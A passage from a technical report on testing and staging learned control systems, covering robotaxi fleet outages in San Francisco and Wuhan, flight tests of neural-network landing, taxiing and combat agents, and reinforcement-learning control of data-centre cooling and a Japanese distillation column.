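Reducing the number of requests addresses the cause of the problem. In the worked example, 20 assistants could keep up if each car sent a request every 50 minutes instead of every ten. But the cars would then cross more dark junctions without confirmation from an assistant. If those confirmations had been catching mistakes, some of the mistakes would now happen on the road. Waymo could estimate how many by counting how often assistants answered "no".

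At the same hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned Waymo's reliance on assistants in the Philippines. About half of Waymo's assistants work there, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The number of assistants probably matters more than where they work, and a power cut in San Francisco doesn't cut power to offices abroad. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo said it analyses demand and can increase remote assistance. Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic, or when the company would have the capacity to respond faster.

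Fixes for blackouts don't cover every event that affects many cars. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The mayor then asked California to set standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies.

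### The Wuhan outage

In Wuhan, a shared fault in Baidu's own systems seems to have stopped the robotaxis. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and reported no injuries. Reuters quotes a traffic officer as saying that at least 100 cars were affected. A July 2026 column on 凤凰网 reports that 80 to 100 were affected and that several vehicles ran into the back of stopped robotaxis.

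Passengers' accounts of the wait vary. One told a newspaper that the screen showed that help would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily. Another said the system repeatedly cut off emergency calls and that reaching customer service took more than 20 calls (凤凰网). The July column describes a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours until traffic police arrived. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) also reports that passengers were stranded for hours. Police and Baidu could have shown how typical these waits were by publishing when the cars stopped and when passengers got out.

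The column says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that made them stop where they were. Customer service gave the first passenger a similar explanation, a network fault. This explanation is plausible but not an official finding. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said it was investigating the root cause and would publish the results. FintecDaily's account five months later mentions no results, and Baidu had still not commented on the cause.

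If the column is right, the cars did what Baidu designed them to do. Stopping in the lane may be tolerable when one car loses its connection on a quiet street, but it is a poor response when a hundred cars do it on ring roads. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that SAE International should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In Smith's view, a system belongs at Level 4 if, while it waits for remote help, it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition. A car that waits in the middle of a junction meets this test only if almost any stop counts as a minimal risk condition.

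The column also describes a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, that would require the car's own system to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre without relying on remote staff when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would remove a cause of failure shared across the fleet, which a more reliable cloud service would only make rarer.

### Tests before the fleet grows

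An operator can look for many of these faults while its fleet is small. The simplest way is to log how often each car requests help during a minor power cut, multiply by the number of cars it plans to run, and compare the result with the number of requests its staff can handle. It could also do this in shadow mode by counting the requests the software would have made while a human drove through junctions where the traffic lights were out.

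A load test checks whether the staff can handle the predicted demand. The operator sends them simulated requests at the blackout rate and measures the delay, since people may take longer on each request when they are tired or hurried. The operator can also overload a small fleet on a closed site by switching off the traffic signals and assigning one assistant to 50 cars. At the rates in the worked example, about 40 cars would end up waiting, the same share as in a fleet of 1,000 with 20 assistants.

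In a forced disconnection test, engineers cut a car's link to the cloud and watch where it stops. Testing one car on a track is enough to reveal that it stays in its lane when it stops. Disconnecting many cars together could expose other problems, such as an overloaded service when they all reconnect in the same second. Drills with the city also test people outside the company. During a simulated blackout, dispatchers could call the company's emergency line, and the company would pass if it answered within California's 30-second limit.

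Operators can also run two software versions in the same city. If a new release stops every car that has it, cars with the old release can still move, and engineers can compare the two versions to help find the fault. This doesn't protect against an outage of a cloud service that both versions need, and cars with the old release keep its known faults for longer.

San Francisco asked state regulators to require emergency plans and both discussion-based and on-road exercises, and to set stricter rules for larger fleets. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its rulemaking. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers issues such as exemptions, permit reinstatement and airports, but its list of issues doesn't include emergency plans.

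The approval of Waymo's expansion in August 2026 shows how such a risk can pass through two agencies without full review by either. The DMV had approved the new areas on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. San Diego's transit agency then objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing San Francisco. In the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road. But they asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and accepted a description of its response teams and procedures. The letter cites no results from a drill, a load test or a forced disconnection, and neither does Waymo's January answer about the blackout. Outsiders can't judge from these documents how the changes would perform in another large outage.

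California has also passed SB 1246, which allows local fines of up to $10,000 when driverless cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). A 40-minute delay like the ambulance's would exceed that threshold, but hundreds of five-minute stops across a city would not, even though together they might do more harm.

Koopman and the engineer Missy Cummings want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). SFTWA, which represents San Francisco's taxi workers, would go further and limit the number of cars for the foreseeable future. Its members compete with robotaxis, and a cap would lead to more injuries if Waymo's cars continue to injure far fewer people than human drivers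 do. Requiring a successful load test before each large expansion would restrict only companies that can't pass it. But a cap, unlike any test, also limits the damage from shared causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

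## Flight tests of learned vision and learned flight control

Developers who test learned controllers in aircraft usually keep a pilot on board, whereas robotaxi companies have removed the driver. In many of these tests, the pilot flies while a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. Shadow mode is a good way to measure performance on this kind of task. Fewer tests use the estimate to steer the aircraft, and much of that work was done in simulators.

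### Checking an estimate against a known position

Airliners can already land automatically at airports with an instrument landing system (ILS), which marks the approach path with radio beams. Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, has worked on automatic landing with cameras instead. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* points out that aircraft can land themselves almost anywhere only if they don't need navigation equipment at every airport. Acubed chose a neural network because it considers hand-written image processing too brittle outside controlled surroundings.

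Learned vision suits shadow mode because a position estimate, unlike a driving decision, has a single correct value. While the pilot flies the approach, a satellite receiver or the instrument landing system (ILS) provides a reference position, and engineers subtract it from the network's estimate to find the error.

The reference has errors too. If they are independent of the network's errors, then:

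measured error² = network error² + reference error²

With a reference error of 10 m, a network with a typical error of 3 m would appear to have an error of 10.4 m, and one with a typical error of 5 m would appear to have an error of 11.2 m. Engineers would struggle to tell the two networks apart, though the 2 m difference matters on a runway 23 m wide.

Silent running also doesn't show what happens when an autopilot follows the estimate. The autopilot moves the aircraft until its estimated distance from the centreline is zero. If the network always places the aircraft 1 m too far to the right, the aircraft settles 1 m to the left of the centreline, which does little harm. A worse network might be accurate near the centreline but mistake the painted edge of the runway for the centreline when the aircraft is near the edge. A gust could then push the aircraft towards the edge, and the autopilot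 would hold it there. Silent running wouldn't reveal this fault if the pilot kept the aircraft on the centreline.

### Airbus's 30 automatic landings

Airbus tested camera-guided flight on an A350 airliner in its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL), which ran from 2018 to 2020. In January 2020, it announced the first automatic take-off guided by image recognition instead of an instrument landing system (Airbus, 2020). Airbus (2020) reports more than 500 test flights by the end of the project. About 450 gathered raw video for developing the algorithms, and only six tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings on each.

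The evidence from the vision system in control comes from about 30 landings. If all of them succeeded without help from the crew, the 3/n rule would rule out only failure rates above one in ten. The final announcement doesn't state whether the pilots ever intervened, and it gives no position errors, weather, light conditions or list of airports. The flights show that a camera-guided airliner can take off and land, which no number of silent flights could have shown, but they provide very little evidence about how often it would fail.

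Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* describes a later Airbus demonstrator project, launched in 2022, with the narrower purpose of landing and taxiing an aircraft after a crew member becomes incapacitated. This use is easier to justify than routine automatic landing, because the system only has to do better than what would happen without it. But such emergencies are rare, so airlines would gain operating experience very slowly, and most of the evidence would have to come from tests.

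### Runway guidance over Florida

A joint study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Swiss company Daedalean gives far more detail about its failures. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes two flights in a Cessna 182 along Florida's Atlantic coast on 31 March 2021. The FAA released the study in May 2022, according to AVweb (2022).

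A camera under the right wing took six images a second. One neural network found the runway in the image, and a second extracted its outline from a crop of 128 by 128 pixels. Hand-written geometric code used the outline and the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position, and a filter smoothed the result. A pilot flew the aircraft while FAA staff on board watched the guidance on a tablet. The system never moved the controls, but people could see its output, so this was closer to advisory mode than to shadow mode.

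Daedalean had stated the system's limits before the flights. It was meant to guide light aircraft between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, on approach angles from 2.5 to 8 degrees. Visibility had to exceed 4 km, and the sun had to be at least 5 degrees above the horizon. The FAA and Daedalean deliberately tested some of these limits.

| Runway | Approaches | Earlier approaches in the training data | Conditions | Result |
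|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian, 10 | 4 | 25 | Clear, scattered cloud | Good guidance, with brief losses of the runway in sharp turns |
| Vero Beach, 12L | 4 | None | Clear, scattered cloud | Good guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach, 12R | 3 | None | Low sun and severe glare | Good guidance |
| Sebastian, 23 | 7 | 2 | Around and after sunset | Useful guidance, starting closer to the runway as the light faded |
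| Melbourne, 9L | 2 final landings | 4 | One by day, one in low light | Good guidance by day, none in low light |

On the first approach, the system's guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. On Daedalean's vertical scale, 0.3 degrees corresponds to about 8 m at 0.3 nautical miles from the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed a GPS uncertainty of 10 m, so the comparison couldn't confirm much finer accuracy near the runway, where it mattered most.

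On one runway the system underestimated both distance and height because the runway width in the database was slightly too small. A single camera can't distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wider one farther away. A width 4% too small makes both estimates 4% too small but leaves the calculated slope unchanged, so the aircraft would seem to be on the correct slope while the system underestimated the remaining distance. Retraining the network wouldn't correct this error, because the network had processed the image correctly.

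The two failures at Vero Beach happened when a parallel runway came into view first. The system couldn't identify the right runway, its uncertainty estimate was very high, and it gave no guidance. That is a safe failure for a display that a pilot can ignore. If the system were connected to an autopilot, the aircraft would need another source of guidance or an automatic way to abandon the landing.

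Between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. A separate detector for unfamiliar images might have caught this, but Daedalean had switched it off because it wasn't finished. Comparing the aircraft's position with the runway database could also help, but the system would then depend on satellite navigation.

On the evening approaches, the system kept giving guidance after sunset, well outside its stated limit on the height of the sun. The guidance was useful, but the software was supposed to stop at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). This limit should be easy to enforce, since a computer can calculate the sun's height from the time and the aircraft's position. FAA pilots also noted that in the evening they could still see the runway when the system couldn't detect it. The camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its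 images darker than the view through the windscreen.

Balduzzi and colleagues say the system lost track of the runway in sharp turns because its slow onboard computer could search for a runway only every 1.4 seconds. They expect better hardware to make such losses highly unlikely, but still want the safety analysis to allow for them. They didn't evaluate the guidance down to touchdown, and they describe their safety assessment as limited in scope.

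The most informative part of the test was the seven approaches to runways that the network had never seen. The system produced no guidance on two of those approaches. Even if all seven were independent, the true failure rate on such runways could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The day of flying was useful because it identified several specific faults for Daedalean to fix, but an operator can't infer from it how often the system would work at a new airport.

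### TaxiNet in closed loop

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline, for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency. As in Akinwande and colleagues' taxiing example, a neural network feeds its estimates to a hand-written steering rule. TaxiNet's camera is on the right wing. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, a 2020 paper on a taxiing system of this design, describes a network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers.

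Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, had TaxiNet steer an aircraft in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing wanted TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. The researchers started the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, in daylight and in weather from clear to stormy. TaxiNet had 10 seconds to bring the aircraft within 1.5 m and then had to keep it there until the end of a 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

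The researchers repeated runs that had failed, replacing the network's estimates with the true values. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the errors came from the network, not the steering rule.

TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses and hides the painted lines. On clear afternoons it was erratic, although the runway was easy to see. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. Boeing hadn't told them which images it had used for training, so they had to find these gaps from the system's behaviour.

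Retraining on the same number of images from a wider range of conditions helped a lot. The best retrained version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%. The latter is about one departure per 83 minutes of taxiing, though few real aircraft start as far off course as these runs did. This version still handled the crossing badly.

Engineers could have found some of these faults in silent runs, since the shadow and the missing lines also appear in images taken from the centreline. Other faults are harder to find that way. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) calculates the starting positions from which TaxiNet would eventually leave the runway. The network caused most of the additional danger near the runway's edges, where a pilot would rarely take the aircraft. The camera was also on one wing, so the images differed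 between the left and right sides, and good performance on one side was weak evidence about the other.

### A monitor that slows or stops the aircraft

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota on a way to use such a network without trusting its output. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a monitor that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline by three conventional methods. It normally uses satellite navigation. If satellite navigation is unavailable or less accurate, it uses a hand-written program that looks for the painted line, and if both fail, it uses the aircraft's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration.

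The monitor predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if it braked. When that point gets too close to the edge, the monitor slows or stops the aircraft. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some needless stops on the runway. A separate check on whether the current images resemble the training data helps decide when the aircraft can resume normal speed.

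The team tested the monitor on deliberately flawed networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace describes the fault in its demonstration as a simulated defect. Introducing a fault deliberately is a fair test of how the monitor responds to faults the engineers expected, but it doesn't show that they had thought of every fault.

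Cofer says the network provides performance and the monitor provides safety, in response to the objection that a monitor accurate enough to supervise the network could steer the aircraft itself. A rough position is enough to detect that the aircraft is heading for the grass, even if it isn't good enough for smooth steering. This response is weakest when satellite signals fail. At a crossing like the one where TaxiNet failed, the line-finding program might also lose the painted line, leaving only the inertial sensors, whose errors grow with time.

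*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tests a similar idea in X-Plane. The network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, and then tested in other weather. When a monitor flagged the network's estimates as unreliable, the aircraft braked to a stop. Over 80% of the runs stopped this way would otherwise have failed. False alarms were therefore a minority, but the network was poorly prepared for the test weather. With a better network, most alarms might be false, for the same reason as with rare ODD exits in cars.

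Stopping works as a fallback on the ground because an aircraft at rest can't run off the runway, although it may block another aircraft that is about to land. An aircraft in the air can't stop, and the nearest equivalent on an approach is to climb away and try again, which still requires safe control and a clear path.

### Real aircraft and real traffic, tested separately

Boeing later moved automated taxiing to a real aircraft, testing it on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center in California in May 2025. In *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick describes the system as based on machine learning, and the tests as part of a project with the European regulator EASA to work out what approval should require.

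Engineers in a trailer typed air traffic control instructions and sent them to the aircraft. According to Boeing (2025), the crew confirmed each instruction, then either taxied by hand or let the system taxi. NASA reports that the aircraft could follow the instructions to the runway without further input from the pilot. The other traffic was simulated because the NASA airfield was much quieter than a normal airport.

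Aerospace America describes a truck fitted with airliner controls, cameras and a laser scanner, which Airbus used to test taxiing and anti-collision software at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. The truck was a step between the simulator and an A350 test aircraft. It exposed the software to a working airport without putting an airliner at risk, but a truck doesn't turn, brake or take up space like an airliner. Boeing's test used the right kind of vehicle but simulated the traffic, so neither test shows how an automated airliner would taxi among other aircraft.

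### Detecting other aircraft

Daedalean also has a traffic detector, which uses cameras to warn pilots of other aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that it has the same design as the company's runway detector, with a neural network that finds objects in each image and conventional software that tracks them from one image to the next. EASA and Daedalean spent ten months on a second joint study of how to assure such networks, using the traffic detector as their example.

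Detecting another aircraft with a camera is hard because it appears so small. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each close 2 nautical miles in 30 seconds. At that distance, a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels over 80 degrees would show an 11 m wingspan as about 8 pixels and the body of the aircraft as less than one. The FAA's standard estimate is that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to see, recognise and avoid another aircraft, so the warning would have to come while the two are at least 0.8 nautical miles apart.

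Silent runs give less reliable evidence about aircraft detection than about landing. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, so engineers can count how many of those the camera missed. But some gliders, drones and older aircraft broadcast nothing, and engineers can't count the ones the camera missed unless another instrument recorded them. A camera would be most useful for detecting these aircraft. If they are smaller or harder to see, the miss rate for broadcasting aircraft will understate how often the camera misses them.

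Shadow-mode logs from ordinary flights also contain few examples of aircraft on a collision course, because pilots rarely get into one and try to leave it quickly. Such an aircraft stays at almost the same point in the image and only grows larger, which makes it harder to detect than one that will pass at a safe distance and moves across the image. Engineers can collect more examples by flying two aircraft towards each other at safely different heights, although the view differs slightly from that on a real collision course.

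The harm a false alarm can do depends on how the detection is used. If a display marks a bird as an aircraft, the pilot wastes a glance, but an autopilot that turned away from the bird could steer towards an aircraft it hadn't detected.

### What approval would require

Developers of conventional flight software follow DO-178C, a standard that requires them to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They do this by tracing the code to requirements and checking that their tests exercise all of it. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains that this doesn't work for neural networks, because no individual number inside a network corresponds to a requirement and a few tests can exercise the whole network without revealing unintended behaviour.

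Cofer expects the first approvals to go to two kinds of network. The first is a network whose failure would have only minor effects, which a regulator could treat as a black box and assess through tests. The second has a critical job but only a few numerical inputs with known ranges, so engineers might be able to verify it thoroughly. Vision networks for landing and avoiding traffic fit neither category, because their inputs are images and their failures can be fatal. Cofer concluded in 2023 that they could not yet satisfy the objectives for critical functions.

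A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a standard to fill this gap, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In Cofer's outline, developers first define the learned component's ODD and show that the training data represent it. They then test how the network handles inputs between its training examples, whether small disturbances cause large changes in its output, and how it behaves near the limits of the ODD. Finally, they check that the version installed on the aircraft's computer keeps the properties of the trained one.

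The standard has taken longer than planned. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, describes it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. After the proposal of November 2025, the agency published a third version of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

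In a September 2026 overview for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that companies were exploring AI to help pilots and air traffic controllers, among other uses. The overview covers guidance, research and proposed rules but mentions no certified learned vision function. The flights by Airbus, Daedalean and Boeing tested experimental systems, and their success didn't amount to approval for ordinary service.

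EASA divides AI into three groups: AI that assists a person, AI that acts under human oversight, and AI that operates with little or no human intervention. Daedalean's landing display belongs in the first group, but the same network connected to an autopilot would fall into the second or third. Evidence from pilot-flown approaches is most useful for the first group. Even for that group, EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

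### A neural network in NASA's F-15

Learned flight control is a harder case because the network affects how the aircraft moves, not only its estimated position. In the 2000s, NASA used a modified F-15 fighter to test one such system, which was meant to help a pilot fly a damaged aircraft. The later version of NASA's network kept adjusting itself during flight, unlike the vision networks described above, which stay fixed.

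NASA used software to simulate damage, making the aircraft behave as if one of its stabilators, the moving surfaces at the tail, had frozen. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, with the network on and off. With it on, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch (nose up and down), but in roll it tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other.

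The oscillation arises from the pilot's reactions to what the network does, so a silent run could not have revealed it. NASA limited the danger by restricting the flight conditions and the size of the network's commands. The pilot could switch back to the conventional control system, and the aircraft could do so automatically if it exceeded set limits. Because the failure was simulated, switching the experiment off restored a healthy aircraft.

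### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control software. In December 2022, agents that had learned air combat in simulation began flying it under a DARPA programme. They had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when an agent flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

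The programme moved from defensive manoeuvres to attacks and then to head-on encounters. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, and DARPA reported that they never had to do so during the dogfights. The aircraft can also return control to its standard system automatically when it exceeds preset limits, such as those on the forces acting on it, even if the pilot hasn't yet noticed a bad command.

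Air combat training also uses an altitude floor, a height that pilots treat as if it were the ground. Some simple physics shows how high the floor has to be. If an aircraft flies at speed v in a dive of angle γ, the safety pilot takes t seconds to react, and the aircraft then pulls up with a net acceleration a, then:

height lost = v · t · sin γ + (v² / a) · (1 − cos γ)

At 400 knots, the aircraft loses about 350 m recovering from a 30-degree dive and about 900 m from a 60-degree one, if the safety pilot reacts in two seconds and pulls out at a net acceleration of four times gravity. A floor 1,500 m above the ground would leave a margin in both cases. Height therefore gives the safety pilot time that a safety driver in city traffic rarely has. It doesn't prevent a collision with the other aircraft, so the pilots also need to keep a minimum distance between the two aircraft.

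Even if none of the 21 flights had needed a takeover, they would rule out only takeover rates above about one flight in seven. The developers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign, or about 5,000 per flight, so the early flights were weak evidence about the later software. Changing the software this much was reasonable for research with a pilot on board, but it meant that the safety of the tests depended largely on the limits and the pilots rather than on the agents' record.

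Saab followed a similar approach in 2025, when software from the company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter in practice combat at long range with a safety pilot on board.

### A learned planner with a conventional backup

Cofer describes a demonstration in which software set the limits instead of a safety pilot. A neural network planned a route around an approaching aircraft, while a conventional planner prepared a second route. A monitor predicted where both aircraft would go and selected a route that kept them far enough apart. The team tested different encounter angles, a moving storm and a network with a deliberate defect.

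A mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, a fault that could easily go unnoticed in a demonstration. The network always turned away, as intended, when the two aircraft flew in the same direction and were less than 2,750 m apart. The analysis was possible because the network's input was a few numbers rather than camera images.

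The ASTM standard F3269-17 covers monitors of this kind for uncrewed aircraft. Cofer explains that its developers want the FAA to accept a monitor as sufficient protection, so that companies can improve the learned part without having the whole aircraft certified again. This would make frequent updates much easier, but it would be safe only if the monitor could prevent every dangerous action. In simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, a car crashed more often with a better controller because the monitor was worse at correcting that controller's mistakes.

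Designers also have to decide which dangers the monitor should cover. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines this choice for a learned autopilot that flies in formation behind a crewed aircraft, with separate protections against collisions and against leaving a geofence. These protections can conflict if the only way to avoid the crewed aircraft is to cross the boundary, so the designers must decide in advance which takes priority.

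## From advice to direct control in data centres and chemical plants

Engineers in process plants had a routine for handing control to new software long before they used neural networks. It comes from model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer uses a model of the plant to predict how temperatures, pressures and flows would respond to possible moves, and chooses the best ones. Qin and Badgwell (2003), who surveyed MPC suppliers, describe the usual procedure. Engineers deliberately vary the plant's inputs and record the response, build a model, and test the controller in a closed-loop simulation. They then install it on the plant's computer with its outputs disconnected, and check its predictions against the live plant before letting it control anything.

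This silent stage tests less than shadow mode in a car does, because engineers check the model's predictions rather than its actions. They can compare a prediction with what actually happened, but only for moves somebody made. If nobody touches a valve during the silent run, a model that is wrong about that valve can still look accurate. The earlier step of moving the inputs on purpose covers such cases.

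Developers of learned controllers have added a stage in which operators receive advice. The full sequence looks like this, though companies often skip or merge steps:

| Step | Who moves the equipment | What engineers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline model | Nobody | Whether the controller works on a simulated plant or old data |
| Silent run | Operators or the existing controller | Whether its predictions fit the live plant |
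| Advice | Operators, who may follow it | Whether experienced staff accept its proposals, and what the accepted ones do |
| Bounded direct control | Learned controller, within set limits | How the plant behaves when the controller responds to its own results |
| Continuous use | Learned controller | How it copes with seasons, wear and maintenance |

### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. Some of its neural networks predicted energy efficiency. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the recommendations within operating limits. Google (2016) tested the system on a live data centre by switching the recommendations on and off, and reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling.

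Two years later the software was setting the cooling directly in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that operators had found the recommendations too much work to carry out and supervise. This workload was a good reason to want automation, but it didn't show that the software was ready for it.

Google added several checks to the software. Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors and predicts the effects of possible actions. It discards low-confidence actions and tests the best remaining ones against limits that the operators wrote. The data centre's own control system then tests the chosen action against a second set of limits before carrying it out. Both sets cover only the dangers that people thought to include. If the software breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to conventional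 rules, and operators can make the same switch at any time.

Google also limited the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. The reported improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures compare the system with the sites' performance before AI control, so a mild winter or better equipment could explain part of the gain. They aren't directly comparable with the 40% from 2016, which came from switching the recommendations on and off.

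### Two buildings on alternating days

A later trial used a much better comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane adapted the method to two commercial sites, a university chiller plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. (In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from numerical rewards that score the results of its actions.)

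Every five minutes the controller, called BCOOLER, considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measurements that had to stay within limits. For an upper limit, BCOOLER kept a combination only if:

average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

With a water temperature limit of 45°F, an average prediction of 44.5°F would pass if the spread were 0.3°F but fail if it were 0.8°F. BCOOLER usually chose the passing combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for disagreement between the networks. It tried a promising combination with less certain predictions 5% of the time.

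At first the plant received BCOOLER's settings but did not apply them until an operator flipped a switch. BCOOLER and Trane's conventional controller then ran each site on alternating days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site, and kept within the limits about as often as the conventional controller. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. But BCOOLER's savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, and the tests ran between the hot and cold seasons, so the results don't establish how much it would save over a whole year.

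Early versions of the model ignored the controller's actions. The conventional controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied many of its settings, so a network could predict energy use with low average error from the weather and the load alone. Such a network was useless for choosing between settings. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as engineers expected. Even after a redesign, the networks couldn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use until the team trained them only on data from BCOOLER's operation. The conventional controller had produced about ten times as much data, but collecting more of it would not have helped.

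Other problems came from the limits and the sensors. BCOOLER had to obey 59 limits on its actions as well as the 24 on measurements, and sometimes these conflicted and left it no permitted action. The team also found that some limits were too strict when they saw the conventional controller take useful actions that BCOOLER wasn't allowed to take. Some sensors stuck, drifted or jumped when somebody recalibrated them. BCOOLER learned that one chiller's sensor read 2°F too high, so it set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F. If a technician had corrected the sensor, the same setting would have delivered water 2°F too warm until retraining adjusted for the change.

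BCOOLER was automatically removed from control if it broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Google or Trane could also switch it off, but only Trane could switch it back on.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The longest published run of direct control comes from a Japanese chemical plant, owned by JSR when the project began and now by ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

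The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked its behaviour against live data and against past data that included periods when problems had occurred, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports that for six months operators reviewed the controller's advice and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system. When the controller later moved the valves itself, it worked within rule-based limits, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) stayed active.

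It ran the column for 35 days from 17 January 2022 without a manual takeover or a batch of substandard product. By the 3/n rule, 35 days without a takeover rule out only rates above about one every 12 days. The takeover count also depended partly on what operators were told when they asked to stop the AI. A member of the plant's staff recalls in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that several operators phoned during those 35 days to ask whether they could, because it was doing things with the valves that they hadn't thought of.

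Yokogawa's 2022 results were mostly qualitative. The product met its specification and the column made good use of waste heat. After almost a year of operation, Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% less steam use than under manual control and announced that ENEOS would adopt the controller permanently. The 40% applies to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the plant's total steam use. Yokogawa also compared the controller with earlier practice, rather than alternating control methods by day as Luo and colleagues did.

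An ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global said that by 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years without model-related problems. If one version had run throughout, that record would rule out problems more frequent than about one every 16 months. But Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the software changed. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, while the later case study says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. If the case study is right, the 35-day run tested a different version from the one in use for most of the four years.

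### What operators filter out

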